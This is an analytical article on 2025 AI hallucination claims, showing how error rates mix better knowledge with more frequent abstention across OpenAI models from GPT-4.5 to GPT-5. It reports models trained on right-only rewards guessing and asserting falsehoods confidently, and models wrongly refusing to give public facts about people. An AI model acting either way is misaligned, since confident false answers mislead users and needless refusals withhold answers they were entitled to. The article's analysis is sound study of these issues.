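# Claims of fewer hallucinations in 2025 AI models: better answers or fewer answers?

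## How right, wrong and withheld answers are counted

A large language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Some of that text reads well but is false, which researchers call a hallucination. In a typical case from OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the company asked a widely used chatbot for the title of one researcher's doctoral dissertation and got three different titles, all wrong.

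In 2025 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI, the makers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok, announced models that hallucinate less or published scores that suggested it. A model can give fewer false answers by answering more questions correctly or by replying "I don't know" more often. Whether the second is an improvement depends on which questions the model declines to answer. The headline percentages don't separate these two causes, and the companies don't all use the same denominator.

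The term "hallucination" also has more than one definition. OpenAI uses it for a confident answer that isn't true. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests from Meta, argue that it should mean output that conflicts with the model's training data or with the text in front of it. For example, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 might name Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. Since the 2024 Paris games that answer has been false, but it agrees with the training data, so Bang and colleagues would not call it a hallucination. The distinction is useful to engineers because the two faults need different repairs. But the developers' 2025 claims mostly concern factual errors, which outsiders can check, so "hallucination" here means a confident false statement.

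### SimpleQA

Several of the claims rest on SimpleQA, a test that OpenAI released in October 2024, or on a revised version of it. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes the original test, which has 4,326 short questions, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each must have a single answer that does not change over time and that someone could have found by the end of 2023. Hired annotators wrote the questions, other annotators answered them without seeing the first answer, and a question was kept only if the two answers matched.

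The questions also had to be hard. The annotators tried each one on four OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and kept it only if at least one of the four got it wrong. An error rate on SimpleQA therefore measures performance on questions chosen to be hard for models, not how often a chatbot misleads people in ordinary use. Some of the benchmark's items are also faulty. After a third annotator worked through 1,000 of the questions, Wei and colleagues estimated the share at about 3%.

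A second language model compares each response with the reference answer and marks it correct, incorrect or not attempted. One sample question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup, and the answer is Wout Weghorst. A reply that names Virgil van Dijk is incorrect, even if it also names Weghorst. "I don't know" and advice to look it up both count as not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with two of the grades.

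SimpleQA grades a hedged answer as correct or incorrect just as it would a confident one, even if the model adds that it is not at all sure. Its error rate therefore includes tentative guesses as well as flat assertions, which fits poorly with a definition of hallucination based on confidence. Abstentions, which SimpleQA labels "not attempted", include vague replies as well as refusals to answer. If the true figure is 120,000, the reply "more than 50,000" counts as "not attempted" because it neither gives the answer nor contradicts it.

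Counting right, wrong and withheld answers gives five measures. The abstention rate is the share of all questions on which the model abstains, and coverage is the share it attempts, so the two add up to one. Accuracy is right answers divided by all questions. Accuracy on attempted answers, which Wei and colleagues call "correct given attempted", is right answers divided by attempts. The error rate, listed in OpenAI's tables as the hallucination rate, is wrong answers divided by all questions.

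OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes an ideal model as one that answers as many questions as it can with as few wrong answers as possible. The first published results showed that these aims conflict. Of the eight models Wei and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet had the lowest error rate, 19.3%, but it abstained on 75% of the questions and got only 5.7% right. OpenAI's GPT-4o abstained on 1%, got 38.2% right and had an error rate of 60.8%. Judged on error rate alone, Claude 3 Sonnet looks about three times as good as GPT-4o, even though it gave about one seventh as many right answers.

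### Four rates from one set of answers

A model's hallucination rate depends heavily on the denominator, as an invented example shows. Two models are asked the same 100 questions. Model A gets 40 right and 60 wrong. Model B gets 38 right and 22 wrong, and declines to answer 40. Developers and testers have published each of the following measures as a rate of hallucination or error.

| Figure | Model A | Model B |
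|---|---|---|
| Wrong ÷ all questions | 60% | 22% |
| Wrong ÷ attempted questions | 60% | 37% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 100% | 35% |
| Not correct ÷ all questions | 60% | 62% |

OpenAI calculates the error rate by dividing the number of wrong answers by the total number of questions. This gives the chance that a model answers a question wrongly. The rate falls when a model withholds an answer that would have been wrong. Withholding an answer that would have been right leaves the rate unchanged, so it doesn't penalize needless abstentions.

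Dividing wrong answers by attempts gives the chance that an answer the model offers is false. Bang and colleagues define their hallucination rate this way, and *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test built from a database of linked facts, also leaves abstentions out of the denominator for one of its two rates. A model could lower this rate by refusing more questions, so Bang and colleagues also report a false refusal rate. On questions drawn from Wikipedia, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest hallucination rate of the 13 models, with 27% of its attempted answers wrong, but it refused 57% of the questions. GPT-4o was wrong on 45% of its attempts but refused only 4% of the questions, and it answered 53% of all questions correctly, compared with 32% for Llama.

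The testing firm Artificial Analysis uses a third denominator in its benchmark of 6,000 questions. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, including abstentions and partly correct answers. This Omniscience hallucination rate measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer. The rate is easy to misread because Model A scores 100% for never abstaining, but a model with 95 right answers and 5 wrong ones would also score 100%.

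Google DeepMind's *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025) uses another measure. It reports cuts in "error rate" on tests that it scores by accuracy, where admitting ignorance earns no more than a false answer. By this measure, model B looks slightly worse than model A, with an error rate of 62% against 60%, although it made 38 fewer false statements.

### Splitting a change into coverage and accuracy

The error rate is the product of two things, how often a model answers and how often its answers are wrong:

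error rate = coverage × (1 − accuracy on attempted answers)

For model B that is 0.60 × (1 − 0.633), or 22%. These quantities also have names in research on classifiers that may decline to decide. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) calls wrong answers as a share of attempted questions "selective risk" and wrong answers as a share of all questions "generalized risk". A patient who already has a diagnosis from such a system needs the selective risk, while someone judging the whole system needs the generalized risk because it also covers the cases the system might decline.

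Because the error rate is a product, a difference between two error rates splits exactly into two parts. Write *C* for coverage and *w* for the share of attempted answers that are wrong:

error rate of A − error rate of B = (*C*<sub>A</sub> − *C*<sub>B</sub>) × (*w*<sub>A</sub> + *w*<sub>B</sub>)/2 + (*w*<sub>A</sub> − *w*<sub>B</sub>) × (*C*<sub>A</sub> + *C*<sub>B</sub>)/2

The method multiplies the change in each factor by the average of the other. The coverage part is (1.00 − 0.60) × 0.483, or 19.3 percentage points, and the accuracy part is (0.600 − 0.367) × 0.80, or 18.7 points, which add up to the full drop of 38. So about half of model B's lower error rate comes from answering less and half from being right more often when it does answer. Demographers have long used this method, since one country's death rate may be higher than another's only because its people are older. The U.S.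 Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* is a manual for it.

A rise in coverage can also offset a fall in the wrong share of released answers. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) kept one model's answers to a set of trivia questions fixed and changed only the filter that decided which of them to release. With the better filter, coverage rose from 20.2% to 30.9%, while the wrong share of released answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. The error rate across all questions barely changed, from 4.6% to 4.5%, so it doesn't reflect the large rise in right answers, from about 16% of all questions to 26%.

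The split cannot explain the accuracy part. A rise in accuracy on attempted answers often does not reflect a gain in knowledge. Suppose model B is model A with no new knowledge, only a rule for withholding answers, and that of the 40 answers it withholds, 38 were wrong and 2 were right. Accuracy on attempted answers rises from 40% (40 of 100) to 63% (38 of 60).

### Knowledge, choice and reluctance

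A lower error rate can have three causes. The model may correctly answer some questions it used to get wrong. It may get better at abstaining mainly on questions it would have got wrong. Or it may abstain more often without getting any better at separating those questions from the ones it would have got right.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* that withholding answers at random lowers the hallucination rate "without improving a single decision". This suggests comparing a model's results with a random-skipping baseline, which is the number of right and wrong answers that would remain if the model had skipped the same number of questions at random. Multiplying the original counts of right and wrong answers by the share of answers that remain gives this baseline.

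| | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Model A, 40 skipped at random | 24 | 36 | 40 | 40% |
| Model B | 38 | 22 | 40 | 63% |
| Model A, 40 wrong answers skipped | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

Random skipping would have removed 24 wrong answers and 16 right ones. Model B has 38 fewer wrong answers than model A and only 2 fewer right ones. Reluctance to answer cannot by itself explain why model B beats random skipping by 14 answers on both counts. Its result is close to the best that model A could have achieved by skipping alone.

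(The baseline credits 24 points of the drop to lower coverage, where the earlier formula gave 19.3. Random skipping removes answers at model A's own rate of error, 60%, while the formula uses the average of the two models' rates. Both sums are exact.)

Some real models land near the baseline. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports on small models trained with different rewards for replying "I don't know" to medical multiple-choice questions. One version of IBM's Granite 3.3 2B never abstained and got 49.1% right and 50.8% wrong. A version with a milder penalty for abstaining withheld 7.0% of answers and got 46.4% right and 46.4% wrong. Had the first version skipped 7% of questions at random, it would have got 45.7% right and 47.2% wrong, so the trained abstention was less than one percentage point better on each measure. When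 the reward for abstaining went up to 0.3, the model abstained on every question, which brought its error rate to zero.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to separate a person's eyesight from their willingness to report a flash, makes the same distinction with two numbers. Discrimination measures how well a model tells apart the cases where it should and should not hold back, and the threshold measures how much evidence it takes to make it hold back. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies both to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and sometimes ought to decline. Between two generations of DeepSeek's model, discrimination barely changed (1.27 to 1.32), while the threshold rose from 0.49 to 0.76. The newer model was more willing to act but about as good as the old one at telling when it should, so a release can apparently change a model's caution without much changing its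 judgment.

Another way to detect reluctance is to change the question so that abstaining becomes the right response. *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026) gives a model two versions of each multiple-choice question, one with the correct option and one with a wrong option in its place. A model with good judgment abstains far more often when the correct option is missing, whereas a merely reluctant model abstains in both versions.

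### What three totals leave open

The random-skipping baseline helps show whether a model chose well which questions to skip or just answered fewer, provided that both models being compared know the same amount. That is usually not guaranteed with two different models. Based on the totals for right, wrong and withheld answers, anywhere from 0 to 40 of Model B's 40 withheld answers could have been right.

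Out of 100 questions, model B answers 38 right and 22 wrong, and withholds 40 answers. If 2 of the withheld answers would have been right, model B could answer 40 questions correctly, the same as model A, and is very good at spotting its own mistakes. If 25 would have been right, it could answer 63 correctly, far more than model A, but it cannot tell when to abstain, because the answers it withholds would be right about as often as the ones it gives. Its accuracy on attempted answers and its margin over the baseline are the same in both cases.

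If the older model answered every question and the newer one gets more right, the extra right answers cannot have come from skipping, though lucky guesses could account for a few. When right answers stay level or fall while abstentions rise, as with model B, the newer model may know more, but the totals give no evidence of it.

Making a model answer the questions it skipped shows whether it has gained knowledge or only abstains more. Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, ran this test on a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that they had trained to avoid false statements. When the model was allowed to abstain, its wrong answers to short questions fell from 60.6% to 27.6%. When it was told to give its best guess every time, its accuracy was about the same as before the training, so the training had taught it when to abstain but had added little or no knowledge.

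Forcing a model to answer can also show that it was withholding answers it could work out. Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, gave three models true-or-false logic problems and added "Unknown" as an extra option. The models chose it 34.5% of the time, and their accuracy dropped by about 20 points. Replacing "Unknown" with an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" had nearly the same effect. When Ling and colleagues removed the option and asked the skipped questions again, the models got about 66% right. Random guessing would give 50%, so a model that could solve a third of the problems and guessed at the rest would score roughly the same. Luck matters much less on a test like SimpleQA, where a blind guess at a name or a date is almost never right.

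Psychologists test human memory in the same way. *Phishing vulnerability compounded by older age, apolipoprotein E e4 genotype* describes a questionnaire called the Quantity–Accuracy Profile, in which people first answer 60 general-knowledge questions with no option to pass and rate their confidence in each answer. They then see the questions and their answers again and decide which answers to report.

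Those confidence ratings offer a second way to compare models. If every answer comes with a confidence, an analyst can drop model A's 40 least confident answers and compare it with model B at the same coverage. In an extreme example from Zhang and colleagues, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Their error rates are 0.05% and 8% of all questions, but the second model might also reach 99% accuracy if it gave only the 5% of answers it was surest of. Wei and colleagues measured confidence by asking the model for a percentage and, separately, by asking the same question 100 times and counting how often the most common answer came back. Both measures tracked accuracy. The stated percentages were consistently too high, but that matters little here because the comparison needs only the order of the answers, from most to least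 sure.

Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, a method that trains models to abstain, across nine combinations of model and question set, and found that it mostly improved the answers. Of the answers TruthRL withheld, 84.3% were ones the original model had got wrong. The figure was 84.6% for a simple outside filter on the untrained model, which withheld answers that changed in meaning from one attempt to the next. TruthRL still made fewer errors when both answered the same share of questions, because training had corrected more of the model's answers than it had spoiled.

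Results for each question, where a developer or tester releases them, can help show whether a model made fewer errors by answering more questions correctly or by declining to answer more often, but they don't settle it completely. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, ran the same models on the same questions with shorter and longer reasoning and tracked how each answer changed. With longer reasoning, xAI's Grok-3 mini made fewer errors on SimpleQA, but 93.1% of the errors that disappeared had become abstentions and 6.9% had become right answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b made more errors the longer it reasoned, and 95.0% of the new errors were on questions it had previously declined to answer.

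## GPT-4.5 and o3: one fall and one rise in OpenAI's error rates

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (February 27, 2025) presented the company's largest model yet and predicted that it would "hallucinate less". It cited results from SimpleQA, where GPT-4.5 got 62.5% of the questions right and 37.1% wrong, while the older GPT-4o got 38.2% right and 61.8% wrong.

OpenAI did not give an abstention rate, but right, wrong and withheld answers must add up to 100%. That leaves 0.4% withheld for GPT-4.5 and nothing for GPT-4o. Wrong answers fell by 24.7 percentage points and right answers rose by 24.3, or about 1,050 of the 4,326 questions. If the fall is split into coverage and accuracy, lower coverage accounts for 0.2 points and higher accuracy on attempted answers for the other 24.5. (In 2024 Wei and colleagues had recorded a 1.0% abstention rate for GPT-4o. On that figure GPT-4.5 abstained slightly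 less than its predecessor, not more.)

The whole fall in the error rate came from more correct answers. GPT-4o already attempted practically every question, so GPT-4.5 could not have gained by guessing more often. OpenAI attributes the improvement to broader knowledge, which it says GPT-4.5 gained from more data and computing power in the first stage of training, when a model learns from huge amounts of text.

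GPT-4.5 rarely abstained either. It failed to answer 37.5% of the questions correctly, including the 0.4% on which it abstained, so its Omniscience hallucination rate would be 99%, about the same as GPT-4o's. Futurism wrote that GPT-4.5 was telling lies in more than a third of its answers. That is roughly right for SimpleQA, whose questions are deliberately hard, but we can infer little from it about ordinary use.

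### PersonQA and a doubtful baseline

OpenAI also tests its models on PersonQA, an internal set of questions about people, based on publicly available facts. It reports the results in system cards, the safety testing documents it publishes with new models. According to OpenAI's *Deep Research System Card* (2025), the questions cover 18 categories of facts. The cards don't give the number of questions, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details, so outsiders can't repeat the test or work out its margin of error. Some of the reference answers were also out of date, so OpenAI's deep research model, which searches the web, sometimes lost marks for correctly listing more children of a well-known person than the test set did.

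The cards describe PersonQA as a measure of "accuracy on attempted answers", but the published figures must be shares of all questions. If they were shares of attempts, right and wrong answers would add up to 100%, but for one model they add up to only 63%. The remainder should be abstentions. Wei and colleagues published SimpleQA abstention rates for some of the same models, which allows a rough check. The remainder in OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) matches their rate of 1% for GPT-4o. For o1-preview, an early version of o1, the remainder is 14%, while their rate is 9.2%. OpenAI may have tested a different version.

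The table's figures for right and wrong answers on PersonQA come from OpenAI, and the last two columns are calculated from them. The models whose names begin with "o" are reasoning models, which OpenAI trains to work through a long chain of thought before answering.

| Model and date of card | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, December 2024 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 63% |
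| o1, December 2024 | 55% | 20% | 25% | 73% |
| o3-mini, January 2025 | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 59% |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | 78% | 19% | 3% | 80% |
| o1, April 2025 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 75% |
| o3, April 2025 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 64% |
| o4-mini, April 2025 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 43% |

The GPT-4o row does not use the figures in OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* (2025), which lists GPT-4o at 28% right and 52% wrong. Two days earlier, in the deep research card, OpenAI had given 50% and 30%, the same as in December. The GPT-4.5 card's figures match those of a smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, which scored 28.4% and 52.4% in OpenAI's *o3-mini System Card* (2025). The text of the GPT-4.5 card also compares the new model with o1-mini, which is missing from its table, in a sentence nearly identical to one in the o3-mini card. OpenAI probably reused the older material and mislabeled the column. The card describes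 its GPT-4o as the most recent public update, so the scores may really have changed, but then their match with the smaller model's would be a coincidence.

Secondary reports disagree as a result. The article *OpenAI’s GPT-4.5 Goes Big* repeats the 28% and 52%. Techzine's *New OpenAI models hallucinate more often than their predecessors* cites the GPT-4.5 card for a GPT-4o error rate of 30%, but the card doesn't contain that number. With 30% as the baseline, GPT-4.5 cut the PersonQA error rate by 11 points, instead of the 33 points implied by the card's table.

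Even the smaller cut understates the improvement, because GPT-4.5 attempted 97% of the questions and GPT-4o only 80%. In the same card, GPT-4.5 and o1 have almost equal error rates, 19% and 20%, but GPT-4.5 got 78% of the questions right and o1 got 55%. GPT-4.5 answered far more questions than o1, but its error rate was no higher because a larger share of its answers were right.

### o3 on PersonQA

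The error rate rose in April 2025 with OpenAI's new reasoning model o3. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) reports that o3 answered more PersonQA questions correctly than o1 (59% versus 47%), but also more incorrectly (33% versus 16%).

Most press coverage focused on the wrong answers. Techzine reported that o3 hallucinated about twice as often as o1, and TechSpot called the result a reversal of years of progress. A New York Times article, relayed in IEEE ComSoc's *Sources* (2025), cited o3's 33% rate as evidence that errors were rising with the new reasoning systems. OECD's *OpenAI's New ChatGPT Models Show Elevated Hallucination Risks* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor, classifies the higher rates as an "AI hazard", something that could plausibly lead to harm but has not yet done so. Willison doubted that the change on one internal test deserved dozens of headlines.

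The error rate did double from o1 to o3. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 "tends to make more claims overall", and so makes more accurate claims as well as more inaccurate ones. The totals support this. o1 left 37% of the questions unanswered, and o3 left 8%. For every 100 questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1 and gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong ones. This is a net benefit only if a wrong answer does less than about 0.7 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

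Of the 17-point rise, 8.9 points come directly from answering more questions and 8.1 points come from lower accuracy on attempted questions, which fell from 75% to 64%. The drop in accuracy could reflect a loss of ability, or it could result from o3 attempting harder questions.

Suppose o3 gave the same answers as o1 to the 63 questions that o1 attempted, 47 right and 16 wrong. Suppose it also tried 29 questions that o1 had skipped and got 12 right and 17 wrong, an accuracy of 41%. Its accuracy on attempted questions would drop to 64%, even though it had not become worse at any question. It is reasonable to assume that skipped questions are harder, because confidence tracked accuracy in Wei and colleagues' tests and a model should skip the questions it is least confident about.

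The random-skipping baseline supports the same conclusion. If o3 had skipped enough extra questions at random to match o1's coverage, it would have kept about 40 right answers and 23 wrong ones, compared with o1's 47 and 16. If the two models can answer about the same questions correctly, then o1 was fairly good at skipping questions it would have got wrong, and o3 answered many of those questions. But the totals are also consistent with o3 being worse at some questions that o1 could answer and better at others. Only results for each question, or a test in which o1 had to answer everything, could rule that out.

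The size of the rise also depends on which measurement of o1 is used. OpenAI had reported 55% right and 20% wrong for o1 in December and again in February. According to a note in the April card, figures for models already in use come from their latest versions and may differ from launch figures. Compared with the December figures, o3's error rate rose by about two thirds instead of doubling, and its 17 extra attempts per 100 questions produced only 4 more right answers and 13 more wrong ones. Higher coverage then accounts for 5.3 points of the 13-point rise, or about 40%.

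o1's own error rate had meanwhile fallen from 20% to 16%, apparently because it answered less. Removing 12 answers per 100 questions at random from the December results would have left about 46 right and 17 wrong, within a point of what OpenAI reported in April. Oddly, o1's SimpleQA scores were identical in both cards. OpenAI may have changed PersonQA or its grading between the two measurements, or it may have repeated the old SimpleQA figures without running the test again. The April pair is the safer comparison for o3 because both models appear in the same table, but the doubling owes something to an o1 that had become more reluctant.

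TechSpot also listed o3-mini among the earlier models that made things up less often than o3. Its PersonQA error rate was less than half of o3's, but it declined to answer almost two thirds of the questions and got only 21.7% right, against 59% for o3. The new small model, o4-mini, attempted 84% of the questions, up from 36.5% for o3-mini, which was a larger increase than from o1 to o3. Its share of right answers rose by 14 points and its share of wrong answers by 33. OpenAI attributed o4-mini's poor result to the limited knowledge of small models. That explains why it did worse than o1 and o3, but not why it did worse than o3-mini, which was also small.

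All of these April figures describe models answering from memory. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), published that July, reports that o3 with web browsing got 96.6% of PersonQA right and 2.4% wrong. The 33% figure fairly measures how o3 did without search, but it is a poor guide to how often people with search enabled would see a false answer.

### A smaller rise on SimpleQA

On SimpleQA, o1 got 47% right and 44% wrong, and o3 got 49% right and 51% wrong. The error rate rose by 7 points, compared with 17 on PersonQA. OpenAI described the effect on SimpleQA as minor.

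o1 had withheld only 9% of its SimpleQA answers, so o3 had far less room to answer more. It took all of it. Its right and wrong answers add up to 100%, which means that, allowing for rounding, it abstained on at most about 1% of the questions. The 9 extra attempts per 100 questions brought 2 more right answers and 7 more wrong ones. Higher coverage accounts for 4.5 points of the rise and lower accuracy on attempted answers for 2.5. That accuracy slipped only from 52% to 49%, so the apparent loss of ability is much smaller here too.

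OpenAI hasn't explained why o1 abstained four times as often on PersonQA as on SimpleQA. Some of the PersonQA abstentions may have been misplaced privacy refusals. OpenAI trains its models to refuse requests for private information about people, and a model could wrongly refuse to give public facts as well. If so, part of o3's gain in right answers would come from fewer such refusals rather than more knowledge.

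### Possible reasons why o3 answered more

OpenAI wrote that it needed more research to understand the cause. A researcher at Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, suggested that the reinforcement learning used for the o-series might be responsible, TechSpot reported. In this kind of training, a model produces answers, receives a score for each and becomes more likely to produce answers like those that scored well. If only right answers score points, a wrong guess scores the same as "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by always guessing.

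*KARL* (2026) shows this in an experiment. Models were trained on 19,200 questions from a public set, with a reward that depended only on whether the answer was right. They reached high accuracy but stopped abstaining altogether and hallucinated heavily. o3's results have the same pattern of more right answers, more wrong answers and hardly any abstentions. OpenAI has not published the rewards it used, so it is not known whether the cause is the same.

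Reasoning training does not always have this effect. In December 2024, o1, also a reasoning model, answered more PersonQA questions correctly than GPT-4o and also abstained more often. *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* (2025) found that the effect depended on which training steps a model had gone through. Models trained first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning generally hallucinated less. Reinforcement learning without that first step made hallucination worse, as did training a model only to imitate another model's reasoning.

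*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?*, an analysis of OpenAI's published scores from mid-2025, also casts doubt on the idea that reasoning is to blame. It found that GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, had also started to decline fewer questions and make more errors, and concluded that OpenAI had made its recent models overconfident. GPT-4.5 was the exception, answering more questions with fewer errors. The analysis describes o3's additional answers as more likely to be wrong than right, which fits the 12 right and 17 wrong on PersonQA. But an accuracy of about 41% on questions that o1 mostly declined is too high for blind guessing, so o1 could probably have answered many of them correctly.

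### o3 and o4-mini as baselines

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 lists o3 as the predecessor of the larger GPT-5 reasoning model and o4-mini as the predecessor of the smaller one. OpenAI remeasured both older models in August 2025 for the comparison. In the April results, o3 answered almost all of the SimpleQA questions and o4-mini answered about 99%. A successor could hardly answer more often, but it could lower its error rate considerably just by answering fewer questions.

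o4-mini gave right answers to 20% of questions and wrong answers to 79%, so abstaining more often would greatly lower its error rate. A model with the same knowledge that withheld half of those answers at random would have an error rate of about 40%, half of o4-mini's, but its right answers would fall to 10%. Because four out of five of o4-mini's answers were wrong, most abstentions would remove an error, and a little skill in choosing which questions to skip would make the result look even better.

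Anthropic's models were already far more cautious than o3 and o4-mini. In *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise*, OpenAI (2025) reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in its hallucination tests, while o3 and o4-mini declined fewer and made more errors. A successor could also halve o3's error rate on PersonQA and still do no better than OpenAI's earlier o1, which was wrong on 16% of the questions.

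## GPT-5 on short questions: the large model and the small one

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 as several models under one name. In ChatGPT, a router sends most questions to a fast model, gpt-5-main, and harder ones to a reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking. Users who reach their usage limit get a smaller version of each. Developers can also use an even smaller reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-nano.

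OpenAI's best-known claims about gpt-5-thinking concern long answers, where it reported that the model's share of false statements was 65% smaller than o3's and that 78% fewer of its responses had a major error. For short answers, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives SimpleQA results for seven models, all without web access. OpenAI published the shares of right and wrong answers, and the last two columns are calculated from those shares.

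| Model | Right | Wrong | Withheld | Accuracy on attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 44% | 52% | 4% | 46% |
| gpt-5-main | 46% | 47% | 7% | 49% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 54% |
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 58% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 46% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 26% |

OpenAI rounded its figures to whole percentages, so each could be off by up to half a point. The withheld share depends on two of these figures and could be off by a full point, so o3 may have abstained on up to 1% of the questions. Chance also adds a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way for a score near 50% on 4,326 questions. A one-point difference between two models therefore means very little.

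The two smallest GPT-5 models have the lowest error rates, at 26% and 31%, compared with 40% for gpt-5-thinking. But gpt-5-thinking-nano gave only a fifth as many right answers as gpt-5-thinking. It also withheld more answers than any other model in the table, and only about a quarter of the answers it gave were right. That share was about the same for o4-mini, which withheld almost none. OpenAI gives no SimpleQA scores for GPT-4.1-nano, which it names as the predecessor of gpt-5-thinking-nano, so the two models cannot be compared on this test.

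### gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main

From o3 to gpt-5-thinking, the error rate fell by 6 percentage points. Correct answers rose by one point and withheld answers by five. OpenAI called this a slight improvement. Answering fewer questions accounts for 2.2 of the 6 points, and higher accuracy on attempted answers accounts for the other 3.8.

If o3 had skipped 5% of the questions at random, it would have answered about 51% right and 44% wrong. gpt-5-thinking did about 4 points better on both. If o3 had skipped only questions it was going to get wrong, it would have answered 54% right and 41% wrong, still a point worse than gpt-5-thinking on each. No model chooses that well, so gpt-5-thinking could probably answer a few more questions correctly than o3, though rounding and chance could account for much of this small gain.

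gpt-5-thinking also remained a frequent guesser. Of the 45% of questions that it didn't get right, it answered 40 points' worth wrongly and abstained on 5. That is an Omniscience hallucination rate of 89%, compared with 100% for o3 and 33% for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

The size of the improvement also depends on which o3 figures are used as the baseline. In April OpenAI had reported 49% right and 51% wrong for o3, and by August the figures were 54% and 46%. Whatever the reason, o3's error rate fell by 5 points between two measurements of a model with the same name, almost as much as the 6-point difference between o3's August figure and gpt-5-thinking's. Compared with o3's April figure, gpt-5-thinking's error rate is 11 points lower.

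The table omits GPT-4.5, which scored 62.5% right and 37.1% wrong in February, better on both counts than gpt-5-thinking six months later. The two measurements may not be strictly comparable, but the 7-point gap in right answers is larger than the shift in o3's scores. On recall of short facts, GPT-5 improved on o3 but did not match the best result OpenAI had already published.

gpt-5-main shows a similar small gain over GPT-4o. Right answers rose by 2 points, wrong answers fell by 5 and withheld answers rose by 3. Lower coverage explains about 1.6 points of the fall and higher accuracy on attempted answers about 3.4. Random skipping by GPT-4o would have left about 43% right and 50% wrong, so gpt-5-main again did better than a merely more reluctant version of its predecessor.

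This gain did not last. On October 3 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress, and it published new scores in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The August 15 version got 46% right and 49% wrong, while the October version got 44% right and 52% wrong. The October scores match those OpenAI had given for GPT-4o in August. Abstentions fell only from 5% to 4%, so most of the increase in errors came from lower accuracy on attempted answers. Rounding could account for at most one point of the 3-point rise in wrong answers. OpenAI didn't comment on the change.

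The wording of the prompt can matter more than the choice between o3 and gpt-5-thinking. Zhao and colleagues put 800 SimpleQA questions to GPT-5 (developers' name for gpt-5-thinking) and told it to answer only when it was sure. At low reasoning effort, it got 41.4% right and 14.9% wrong, and withheld 43.7%. Its error rate was 25 percentage points lower than in OpenAI's own result, and its share of right answers was 14 points lower. The smaller sample or the reasoning setting may explain some of this, but the most obvious difference is the instruction to answer only when sure.

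Zhao and colleagues also ran GPT-5 with the same instruction and almost no reasoning, and it got 20.1% right and 24.5% wrong. Allowing it to reason doubled the right answers and cut wrong ones by almost 10 percentage points. The model also answered more of the questions, 56% instead of 45%, so abstention cannot explain the improvement. Brief reasoning apparently helped it retrieve facts it had already learned.

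### gpt-5-thinking-mini

The small reasoning model changed far more than the large one. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got three quarters of them wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong, about a third of o4-mini's error rate. It also got slightly fewer right, 22% compared with 24%.

The error rate fell by 49 points. Answering fewer questions accounts for about 33 of those points, and higher accuracy on attempted answers for about 16. That accuracy rose from 24% to 46%, but this isn't evidence that the new model knew more, because it gave no more right answers than the old one.

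gpt-5-thinking-mini was good at choosing which questions to skip. If o4-mini had skipped questions at random until it answered only 48% of them, it would have got about 12% right and 36% wrong. gpt-5-thinking-mini got about 10 points more right and 10 points fewer wrong. Perfect selection from o4-mini's answers would have given 24% right and 24% wrong, only 2 points better on each measure than gpt-5-thinking-mini's actual result. Compared with o4-mini, gpt-5-thinking-mini gave roughly 24 fewer wrong answers for each right answer lost, although rounding means the true ratio could be anywhere from about 16 to 50.

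OpenAI reads the figures in much the same way. In the system card, it credits gpt-5-thinking-mini with a significant improvement in "abstention behavior" but does not claim that the model knows more. A month later, OpenAI argued for changing how tests award points, and used the same pair to show that guessing adds a few right answers and many wrong ones.

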